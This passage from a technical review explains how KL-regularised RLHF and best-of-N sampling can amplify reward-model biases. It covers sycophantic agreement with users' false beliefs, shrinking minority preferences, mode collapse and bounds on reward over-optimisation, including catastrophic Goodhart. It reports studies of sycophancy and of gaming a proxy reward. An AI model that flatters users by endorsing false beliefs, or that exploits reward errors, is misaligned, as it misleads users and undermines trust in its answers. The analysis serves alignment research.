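The direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average weight. The factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference policy agrees, is 0.25 when it agrees half the time, 0.09 when it agrees 10% of the time, and close to zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always disagrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification.

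That conclusion doesn't always hold when the penalty is weak, because m₁ can grow faster than p shrinks. If one reference response in 1,000 agrees with the user and agreement earns a bonus of 10β, the optimal policy agrees 96% of the time. A confident model is safer in practice mainly because training seldom samples an agreeing response, and so rarely reinforces it.

When β is large compared with the differences in score, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change becomes approximately

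p(1 − p) × reward gap / β.

In the worked example, this approximation predicts a rise of 4.5 percentage points at β = 1, where the true rise is 5.5. At β = 0.1 it predicts 45 points, but the true rise is 84. The approximation is mainly useful for finding the direction of a small shift, which is given by the sign of the reward gap. The second theorem extends this to a whole set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average over the prompts, the optimal policy agrees more often on average than the reference policy at every penalty strength above some threshold. Agreement may still fall on some individual prompts.

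### Why rare high scores can reverse the direction

The exponential weight magnifies the highest scores, so a few extreme responses can matter more than the average score. Shapira and colleagues show this with a small example in which every agreeing response scores 1, while most correcting responses score 0 and a small fraction score much higher.

Suppose that fraction is 1%, that those responses score 3, and that the reference policy agrees half the time. The average score is then 1 for agreement and 0.03 for correction, a gap of 0.97 in favour of agreement. As expected, the optimal policy at β = 1 agrees more often than the reference policy, 70% of the time. But it agrees only 60% of the time at β = 0.5 and 3% at β = 0.25.

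A lemma in the paper explains this reversal. As the penalty weakens, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreement and reward under the current optimal policy, no longer under the reference policy. The optimal policy's corrections increasingly come from the few that score highly. Once the average score of its corrections passes 1, at a β of about 0.77, the covariance turns negative and agreement starts to fall.

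The reversal in this example helps the user, but it would be dangerous if the two groups were exchanged. A reward model could score corrections higher on average and pass an audit of its reward gap, yet give very high scores to a few unusually persuasive agreeing responses. The optimal policy would then agree less often than the reference policy at β = 1, but would almost always agree at β = 0.25. However, the policy must sample these responses before training can reinforce them. In the example they make up 0.5% of all reference responses, so a GRPO group of 16 samples from the reference policy would contain at least one about 8% of the time.

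Real scores can be uneven in this way. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores of 128 responses to each of three randomly chosen prompts and found distributions with different degrees of skew. Three prompts are too few to show how common a reversal is.

### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N obeys a similar equation. Let U be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If there are no ties, then

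change in the average of g = N × Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)).

A response wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1), and the winning response can be in any of the N positions. This equation describes exactly what the procedure does, whereas the optimal-policy formula describes an ideal that training may not reach.

In best-of-N sampling, the weight is a power of the response's rank, so the size of a score difference no longer matters. If each response either agrees or corrects, best-of-2 raises the share of agreeing responses exactly when a random agreeing response outscores a random correcting one more than half the time. Under a KL penalty, the direction of a small shift depends instead on which group has the higher average score, so the two methods can move a behaviour in opposite directions with the same reward model.

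The effect of the bias can also reverse under best-of-N sampling as N grows. In the example with the rare high-scoring corrections, best-of-4 returns an agreeing response 92% of the time, best-of-64 73%, and best-of-1,000 less than 1%. An auditor who tested only N = 4 would wrongly predict that strong optimisation increases agreement.

### How labellers' choices create the gap

The theorems so far take the reward as given. To find where a gap in favour of agreement comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing response, then average these over the pairs the reference policy would produce. They call this average the mixed-pair bias.

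If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly and the data are unlimited, the fitted difference in score for each pair equals the log-odds of the labellers' choice. Averaging both sides shows that the reward gap equals the mixed-pair bias. Reward learning then adds no bias, so a gap in favour of agreement comes from the labels.

It is tempting to conclude that the gap favours agreement whenever most labellers do. Shapira and colleagues prove that this does not follow, because the gap averages log-odds and a rare but lopsided loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses are mildly flattering, and that labellers choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something dangerous, and labellers choose it 1% of the time. Overall, labellers choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. The average score of the agreeing responses, with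 corrections at 0, is

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09,

so the reward gap slightly favours correction.

This negative gap offers little protection against amplification, because the optimal policy can drop the dangerous agreeing responses and keep the flattering ones. If the reference policy agrees half the time, agreement falls only when β is above about 10, where the policy hardly changes. Agreement rises to 57% at β = 1 and to 67% at β = 0.5. The average gap can therefore be negative despite a majority preference, and fine-tuning can still amplify agreement.

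Labellers' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one constructed case with four responses, the preferences run in a circle, and the mixed-pair bias is 0.32 in favour of agreement while the fitted reward gap is 0.07 in favour of correction. Shapira and colleagues bound the damage. If the true and fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average, then

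reward gap ≥ mixed-pair bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 3 percentage points, the last term is 0.33. The theorem then guarantees a gap in the same direction only if the labels favour agreement by at least that much, or about 58 to 42 if the odds are the same for every pair.

Evidence from real labels points to a weak and uneven preference for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in terms of 23 features, then predicted the human choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. From an even start, 6 points correspond to a reward gap of 0.24,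 which at β = 0.1 makes the odds of the favoured response 11 times as large.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with users' valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The gap between these shares was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset labelled by people in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

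Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labellers may choose responses that agree with the user because those responses seem supportive, or because the labellers share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and independent labellers should reduce it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena is consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and participants.

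### Measuring the gap and testing its direction

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on questions from SycophancyEval, a test set Sharma and colleagues built from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" to a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

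The model generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 under a hidden instruction to support the user's view and 64 under one to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses meant to support the user's view had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

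The reward favoured the correction on most prompts. The measured gap may also include a preference for style, because the two instructions probably changed the tone and length of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some prompts have little to do with facts, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreeing is harmless.

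The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model, which received no instruction to agree or to correct. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The setup partly guarantees this result, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. The result is informative mainly because gaps measured on one model's instructed responses predicted the direction of change in another model's uninstructed ones.

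They also compared an open model before and after PPO training and found more sycophancy afterwards. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because it covers one pair of models and does not isolate the effect of the reward gap. Sharma and colleagues had earlier optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, which is consistent with the covariance theorem because each form has its own covariance with the reward.

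To train models with a controlled difference in reward, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they had Claude Opus generate one grading rubric that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each rubric. Models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on the suppressing rubrics, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps and 2.95 points after 1,000. The difference grew with training, as the theory predicts for a constant gap in reward, but it was small compared with the overall rate of about 38%.

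Sycophancy also has sources other than reward optimisation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. The pretrained models already shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up a correct answer after "Are you sure?" was mostly absent from the pretrained models and appeared with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models. The theorems describe only how this last step changes the reference policy, which may already be sycophantic.

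### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

If a reward gap raises agreement, subtracting enough from the score of agreeing responses should prevent the increase, and Shapira and colleagues work out how much is enough. They require that, on prompts with a false belief, the trained policy agrees no more often than the reference policy. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the unconstrained optimum π*. The original objective equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence from π*, so the closest policy also has the highest value of that objective.

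Let A(y) be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for the new condition gives a policy of the same exponential form, with a penalty λ on agreement:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λA(y)) / β).

Under this policy the odds of agreement are

p/(1 − p) × exp(−λ/β) × m₁/m₀.

If π* agrees more often than the reference policy, the smallest sufficient penalty brings the odds back to exactly p/(1 − p). This requires exp(−λ/β) × m₁ = m₀, and therefore

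λ = β ln(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the condition already holds and λ is zero. For a fixed bonus b, the ratio m₁/m₀ is exp(b/β), so λ equals b and subtracting it removes exactly the bonus at any penalty strength. In other cases, the right amount to subtract depends on β. In the example with rare high-scoring corrections, λ is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0.25. Subtracting the average gap of 0.97 would overcorrect at all three values of β.

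The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they rank against each other. It also prevents agreement from increasing but doesn't reduce it, so if the reference policy agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time, the corrected policy does too.

Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts with a false belief, which keeps the average rate of agreement constant but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions require detecting, during training, that the user's belief is false and that the response agrees with it. Agreement can be implicit, for instance in what a response leaves out. A detector that misses such cases does not reduce their reward, so training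 with the penalty would favour the kinds of agreement it misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. The closest experiment is in an earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), which used best-of-N with up to 32 samples. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to score each response for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They tested this with requests for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. With the original reward, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as N increased, and with the penalised reward it did so less.

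That result supports penalising a detected form of sycophancy, but it does not test whether λ is the smallest sufficient penalty. Papadatos and Freedman scaled their penalty by a different rule, so that its typical variation was three-quarters that of the reward. The result also comes from best-of-32 sampling, which never updates the model and moves at most about 2.5 nats from the reference policy. A long training run would give a policy much more opportunity to exploit the probe's mistakes.

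## How minority preferences shrink even when the reward model is accurate

A fine-tuned policy can under-represent a minority preference for two separate reasons. Optimisation can exaggerate a majority preference that the reward model has measured correctly. The reward model can also inherit a distortion from its training data, for instance when it fits one score to groups who want different things.

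### A 60 to 40 preference under the KL penalty

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes a perfect reward model to isolate the effect of optimisation. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, the only two responses are coffee and tea, and 60% of annotators prefer coffee. The exact Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points. A policy that reproduced the annotators' preferences would suggest coffee 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. With more than two responses, it means giving each one a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward.

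The KL-regularised optimum is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If 60% of annotators prefer coffee to another drink, and the reference policy suggests each half the time, the optimal odds of coffee are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, so the policy matches the annotators. At β = 0.1 they are 1.5^10, or about 58, so the policy suggests coffee in 98% of its answers. With no KL penalty, it would suggest coffee every time even if only 51% of annotators preferred it.

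The reference policy's own preference for one drink adds a second distortion:

| Reference policy's share for coffee | Optimal share at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

If the reference policy suggests coffee 10% of the time, a β of about 0.16 produces the 60 to 40 split. But if it suggests coffee 90% of the time, no value of β produces that split, because the reward favours coffee and can only raise its share. So no single value of β can correct the policy on every prompt.

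Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the reference policy almost never gives one of the two responses, and the optimal policy almost never gives it either, whatever people prefer. A smaller KL coefficient β weakens this inherited skew but exaggerates the majority preference reflected in the reward.

An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates the two effects:

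−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[ln π_ref(y|x)].

H(π) is the policy's entropy. The second term favours responses to which the reference policy already assigns high probability. Preference matching needs an entropy weight of exactly 1 and no second term. The same paper proves that the optimum gives every response a non-zero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few. That guarantee is weak in practice, since at β = 0.01 the policy in the coffee example would suggest tea about once in 4 × 10^17 answers.

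### Deriving the preference-matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues look for a function R that, when added to the reward, makes the preference-matching policy optimal. For one prompt with possible responses numbered i, the task is to maximise

Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)),

with the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π_i to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0.

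Under preference matching, r_i = ln π_i + constant. Substituting this leaves

R(π) + π R′(π) = −ln π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ are constant when averaged over the policy's responses, so they do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term, −ln π, averages to the policy's entropy. The objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with no coefficient to tune. It equals a constant minus the policy's KL divergence from the preference-matching policy, which confirms that the preference-matching policy maximises it.

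The derivation treats each string of text as a separate response, so an opinion with many wordings can get too much probability. If the policy could recommend tea in nine equally good ways and coffee in only one, preference matching would give coffee 1.5/(1.5 + 9), or 14%, although 60% of people prefer it. Meaningless strings also far outnumber sensible ones, and the entropy term encourages the policy to produce them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, with this regulariser, the outputs did not read as natural language. The model's perplexity, which is low when each token is predictable from the ones before it, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty.

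Their practical version applies the entropy term only to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold. Below it, the usual log-ratio penalty applies.

### Tests on two language models

Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B with PPO on the HH-RLHF data. For each of 12,500 test prompts, they generated two responses and calculated the policy's relative probability for each. They then compared these probabilities with the reward model's predicted preferences using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.

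| Model and β | Mismatch: KL penalty → new method | Perplexity | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 5.48 → 6.17 | 131 → 256 |
| Llama 2 7B, 0.5 | 1.98 → 1.46 | 4.91 → 5.57 | 115 → 253 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 4.82 → 5.64 | 108 → 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 6.81 → 7.08 | 110 → 229 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.5 | 1.20 → 0.97 | 6.71 → 7.21 | 111 → 255 |
| OPT-1.3B, 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 6.64 → 6.78 | 89 → 241 |

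The mismatch fell by between 13% and 41%. The paper's headline figures, 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, come from different values of β, and each row above uses the best of three thresholds. The new method also roughly doubled response length. It lowered entropy in every row, so the results show no sign that the answers became more varied.

These experiments mainly concern the skew from the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues treated r/β as the true reward, so the target preferences became more lopsided along with the policy as β fell. Their measure is also an imperfect guide to opinions. A long response has a much lower probability than a short one because it contains more tokens, so two sampled responses can have very unequal probabilities even if the policy expresses their opinions equally often.

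### The best answer or a faithful spread

Many users want one good answer, and matching the split in preferences can make that answer worse. Suppose 60% of users prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, but the developer doesn't know who prefers which. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 60% of users. Suggesting coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. When a question has a correct answer, matching would be worse still, because it would reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

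Xiao and colleagues answer that matching should apply only to prompts where the response depends on opinion or taste. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A policy that always names the more popular dish is of little use for estimating that split. The same applies to simulated surveys and brainstorming, where people use many answers together.

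Even on matters of taste, some disagreement is error. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) cites a 37% disagreement rate between annotators in HH-RLHF, and argues that favouring the majority can remove noise, as a vote does. Its method gives the entropy and reference terms separate weights. With an entropy weight of 1 and a reference weight of 0.1, a model that suggests coffee 90% of the time before fine-tuning would suggest it 65% of the time afterwards, compared with 99.8% under the ordinary penalty at β = 0.1. In the paper's experiments, settings between standard training and proportional representation gave the best results. That seems a sensible compromise where annotators disagree partly by mistake, but the right setting depends on how much of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

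### Mode collapse as the optimum

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that even perfect optimisation of the usual objective would often produce a narrow range of answers. When rewards differ, a small β concentrates the optimal policy on the highest-scoring responses, as in the coffee example. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy at any β, so a rare answer stays rare relative to an equally good common one.

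In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so training probably added to the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. Training samples a common answer more often and so reinforces it more often, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance.

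Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the problem to the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), because minimising it can make a policy concentrate on one group of likely responses. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this happens when the policy is too simple to represent the whole target, and that a flexible policy can reach a varied or a narrow optimum with either direction. In the even-reference example at β = 0.1, their formula for the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), gives coffee 89%, which is lower than the 98% under the usual penalty but still far from 60%.

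Their remedy raises the reward of good but rare responses until all responses above a quality threshold are equally likely at the optimum. They tried it on creative prompts with Qwen3-1.7B and a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 with the usual KL direction and 4.62 with the opposite direction, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. The method did not improve on GRPO in a measure of variety in meaning. Because it is designed to make good responses equally likely, it would also turn a 60 to 40 preference into 50 to 50 if both answers passed the threshold.

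### When annotators prefer typical text

Annotators may themselves reward a lack of variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns the second term into π_ref^(α/β). The optimal policy is therefore

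π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without the bias, these shares stay the same. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. Lowering β to 0.025 raises the exponent to 5, and the most typical joke's share rises to 92%. A reward model that perfectly predicted the annotators' choices would produce the same result.

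To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the response that was more likely under a base model was also rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A one-standard-deviation increase in typicality raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Some of this may be a preference for clear writing, since equally correct responses can still differ in quality.

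These estimates cannot go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If every response had 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 would correspond to an α of 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.06, instead of the 6.7 that direct substitution gives.

Preference training causes only part of the loss of variety. On a poem-writing task, Zhang and colleagues found that the variety score for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. When they asked the model for several poems with a probability for each, the score stayed at around 30% after each stage of training, so much of the variety was still available. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions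 They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar contrast between the distributions models can describe and the answers they give. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

Fine-tuning can restore variety when the training data contain it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares how often two independent answers to the same prompt match for models and for humans. If humans split 60 to 40 on a question, two of their answers match 52% of the time. If a model splits 98 to 2, its answers match about 96% of the time, which gives a ratio of roughly 1.8. On three social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models tested had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. Supervised fine-tuning on enough survey responses brought all four close to 1. On programming tasks, the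 ratios were 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, so some models were more varied than the human programmers.

### Averaging groups into one reward

The coffee example treats the population as a single distribution, but a 60 to 40 split can hide two groups with strong and opposite preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a group that chooses coffee 95% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that chooses tea 95% of the time. Overall, coffee wins 59% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.36 points. The gap would be the same if every annotator were close to indifferent and chose coffee 59% of the time. At β = 0.1 and with an even reference policy, the optimal policy suggests coffee 97% of the time, so the second group is almost never offered the tea it prefers.

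*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward fitted to several groups learns a combination of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. A group that supplies few labels therefore has little influence, however many of its members use the model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that these losses accumulate, so a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a poor match on all three.

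With three or more responses, a single reward may be unable to reproduce the preferences of a mixed population. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case in which annotators rarely compare responses A and B but often compare each with C. The fitted reward is accurate for the common comparisons but not for A against B. The reference policy produces A and B equally often and almost never produces C. A KL limit of ln 2 is just enough to move all the probability to either A or B, so fine-tuning mainly depends on the comparison that the reward model gets wrong. In the worst case, the loss in users' average satisfaction grows exponentially with how consistently each user chooses the response they prefer.

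*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested preference averaging on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated annotators. One group of annotators preferred concise answers, another detailed ones and the third technical ones. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of the choices correctly overall, 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst-served. When the researchers sorted the data into three clusters and trained a separate model on each, accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

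The gain in accuracy supports separating incompatible preferences, but the experiment does not show a majority outvoting a minority. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority, but all three had 20 members. The single model also did worse than random guessing overall, so it learned little from the pooled data. Holding out a quarter of the annotators for testing left only about 80 test comparisons per group, so the gap could have narrowed by chance. The researchers did not train a policy, so how far optimisation would widen these differences is untested.

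## Bounds on the damage a reward error can do

The calculations so far assume a known error, such as a fixed bonus for one feature. In practice, developers don't know which responses their reward model misjudges, and can at best bound the size of the errors. Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward. It stands in for a better standard, the gold reward. Several theorems bound how badly a policy trained on the proxy reward can perform under the gold reward. Theorems that assume less about the errors give weaker guarantees.

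### An error of at most ε everywhere

Suppose the proxy r and the gold reward r_gold differ by at most ε on every possible response to a prompt. Dividing the optimal policy for one by the optimal policy for the other gives

π*_r(y) / π*_gold(y) = exp((r(y) − r_gold(y))/β) × Z_gold / Z_r.

The reference policy cancels. The exponential is at most exp(ε/β). Each Z is an average of exp(reward/β), so changing every reward by up to ε changes Z by a factor of at most exp(ε/β). The probability of any response therefore differs between the two policies by a factor of at most

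exp(2ε/β).

With ε = 0.2, this factor is about 1.5 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.1. Errors of this size are easy to miss because they separate two equally good responses by at most 0.4 points, which corresponds to a 60% preference for one of them under the Bradley-Terry model.

Only rare behaviours can change by nearly the full factor. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the proxy scores those with some feature 0.2 too high and the rest 0.2 too low. At β = 0.1, a feature that appears in 0.1% of reference responses rises to 5.2%, or 52 times its original rate. If it starts at 50%, it rises to 98%, less than double.

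The loss in value has a much tighter limit. Switching from the gold reward to the proxy changes any policy's KL-regularised objective by at most ε, so the proxy's optimal policy scores at most 2ε below the optimum on the gold objective, at any β. In the example where the feature rises from 50% to 98%, the loss is only 0.06 points, so a small loss in the objective is not evidence that a bias stayed small.

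*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) makes the same assumption for best-of-N. The gains in proxy and gold reward can then differ by at most 2ε times a factor that depends on N. With ε = 0.2, this bound is 0.19 points at N = 4 and 0.37 at N = 64.

Nobody can check a reward model on every possible response, and its errors may be much larger on unusual text than on the text it was trained on. The other bounds therefore make assumptions about how errors are distributed over the responses a model actually writes.

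### Large errors that are rare

Scores are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every number λ,

ln E_ref[exp(λ(r − E_ref[r]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

By Dymetman's identity, no policy's KL-regularised objective can exceed β ln Z. This is the entropy inequality, also called the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let K be the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and set λ = 1/β. Applying the inequality to the score minus its reference average gives

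E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every positive λ, so the tightest limit comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ. Substituting it gives

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ√(2K).

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the average score can rise by at most 2σ, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats. Mroueh notes that no training algorithm can exceed this ceiling, because it depends only on the scores of the reference policy's responses. The KL-regularised optimum reaches it exactly when the scores are normally distributed. Best-of-16 comes close, with a gain of 1.77σ for normal scores against a ceiling of 1.92σ. Somewhat heavier (sub-gamma) tails add a term proportional to the KL divergence to the ceiling. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the gain in true reward also cannot grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence.

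The inequality applies to any function of the response, including the error r − r_gold. If the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ_e, its average can rise by at most σ_e√(2K), so

gold gain ≥ proxy gain − σ_e√(2K).

Suppose σ_e is 0.5 and the policy has moved 2 nats from the reference model. Up to 1 point of the proxy gain may be error, so a proxy gain of 1.2 points guarantees a gold gain of only 0.2. At 8 nats, up to 2 points may be error, so a proxy gain of 1.8 does not guarantee any gold gain.

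The error usually accounts for less of the gain than in the worst case. If gold reward and error are independent and normal, the error's share of the gain equals its share of the variance in proxy scores. With a proxy standard deviation of 1 and σ_e = 0.5, the error's share is a quarter, compared with a half in the worst case. In this model the gold reward keeps rising linearly as 1/β grows. Over-optimisation, where the gold reward first rises and then falls, requires a different relation between error and quality among the highest-scoring responses.

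Mroueh derives a penalty on the gold gain by assuming that the proxy increasingly overestimates quality as the policy moves away from the reference. The derivation is correct, but the decline it is meant to explain is already built into the assumption.

The entropy inequality also limits how much fine-tuning can change the frequency of any feature of the responses. A variable that is 1 when a response has the feature and 0 otherwise is sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most ½, so the feature's frequency can change by at most √(K/2). This is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02 nats and 50 points when K is 0.5 nats. From 2 nats onwards, the bound is at least 100 points, so it no longer restricts the change. The bound holds for any reward model, however biased, and for the outcomes of any demographic group if K is measured on that group's prompts.

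### Heavy-tailed errors and catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where extreme scores are more common because the score distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The average Z is then infinite at every β, so the KL-regularised objective has no maximum and the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies.

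Their main theorem states that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any chosen average score while staying as close to the reference policy as one likes. The proof constructs it. Take a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses above it to c/t, for some constant c. These responses score more than t, so the average rises by at least about c. The KL cost is roughly

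(c/t) × ln((c/t) / P(score > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the original policy scores above a threshold t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy does so with probability c/t, where c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy exceeds it 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. Its average score rises by about 15 points, and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.002 nats. If the original probability were e^−t instead, the divergence at a threshold of 1,000 would be about 9.9 nats, and raising the threshold further would not reduce it.

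Another theorem extends this result to language models, which can produce any distribution over complete responses given suitable probabilities for each token. If the gold reward is light-tailed, the entropy inequality forces its gain towards zero as the KL divergence shrinks. The policy can then have a very high proxy reward and be no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

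The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the example, the policy would first have to sample a response that the reference policy writes once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which leaves room for quality to improve. A model with a limited response length also has finitely many possible responses, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The result is still relevant in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

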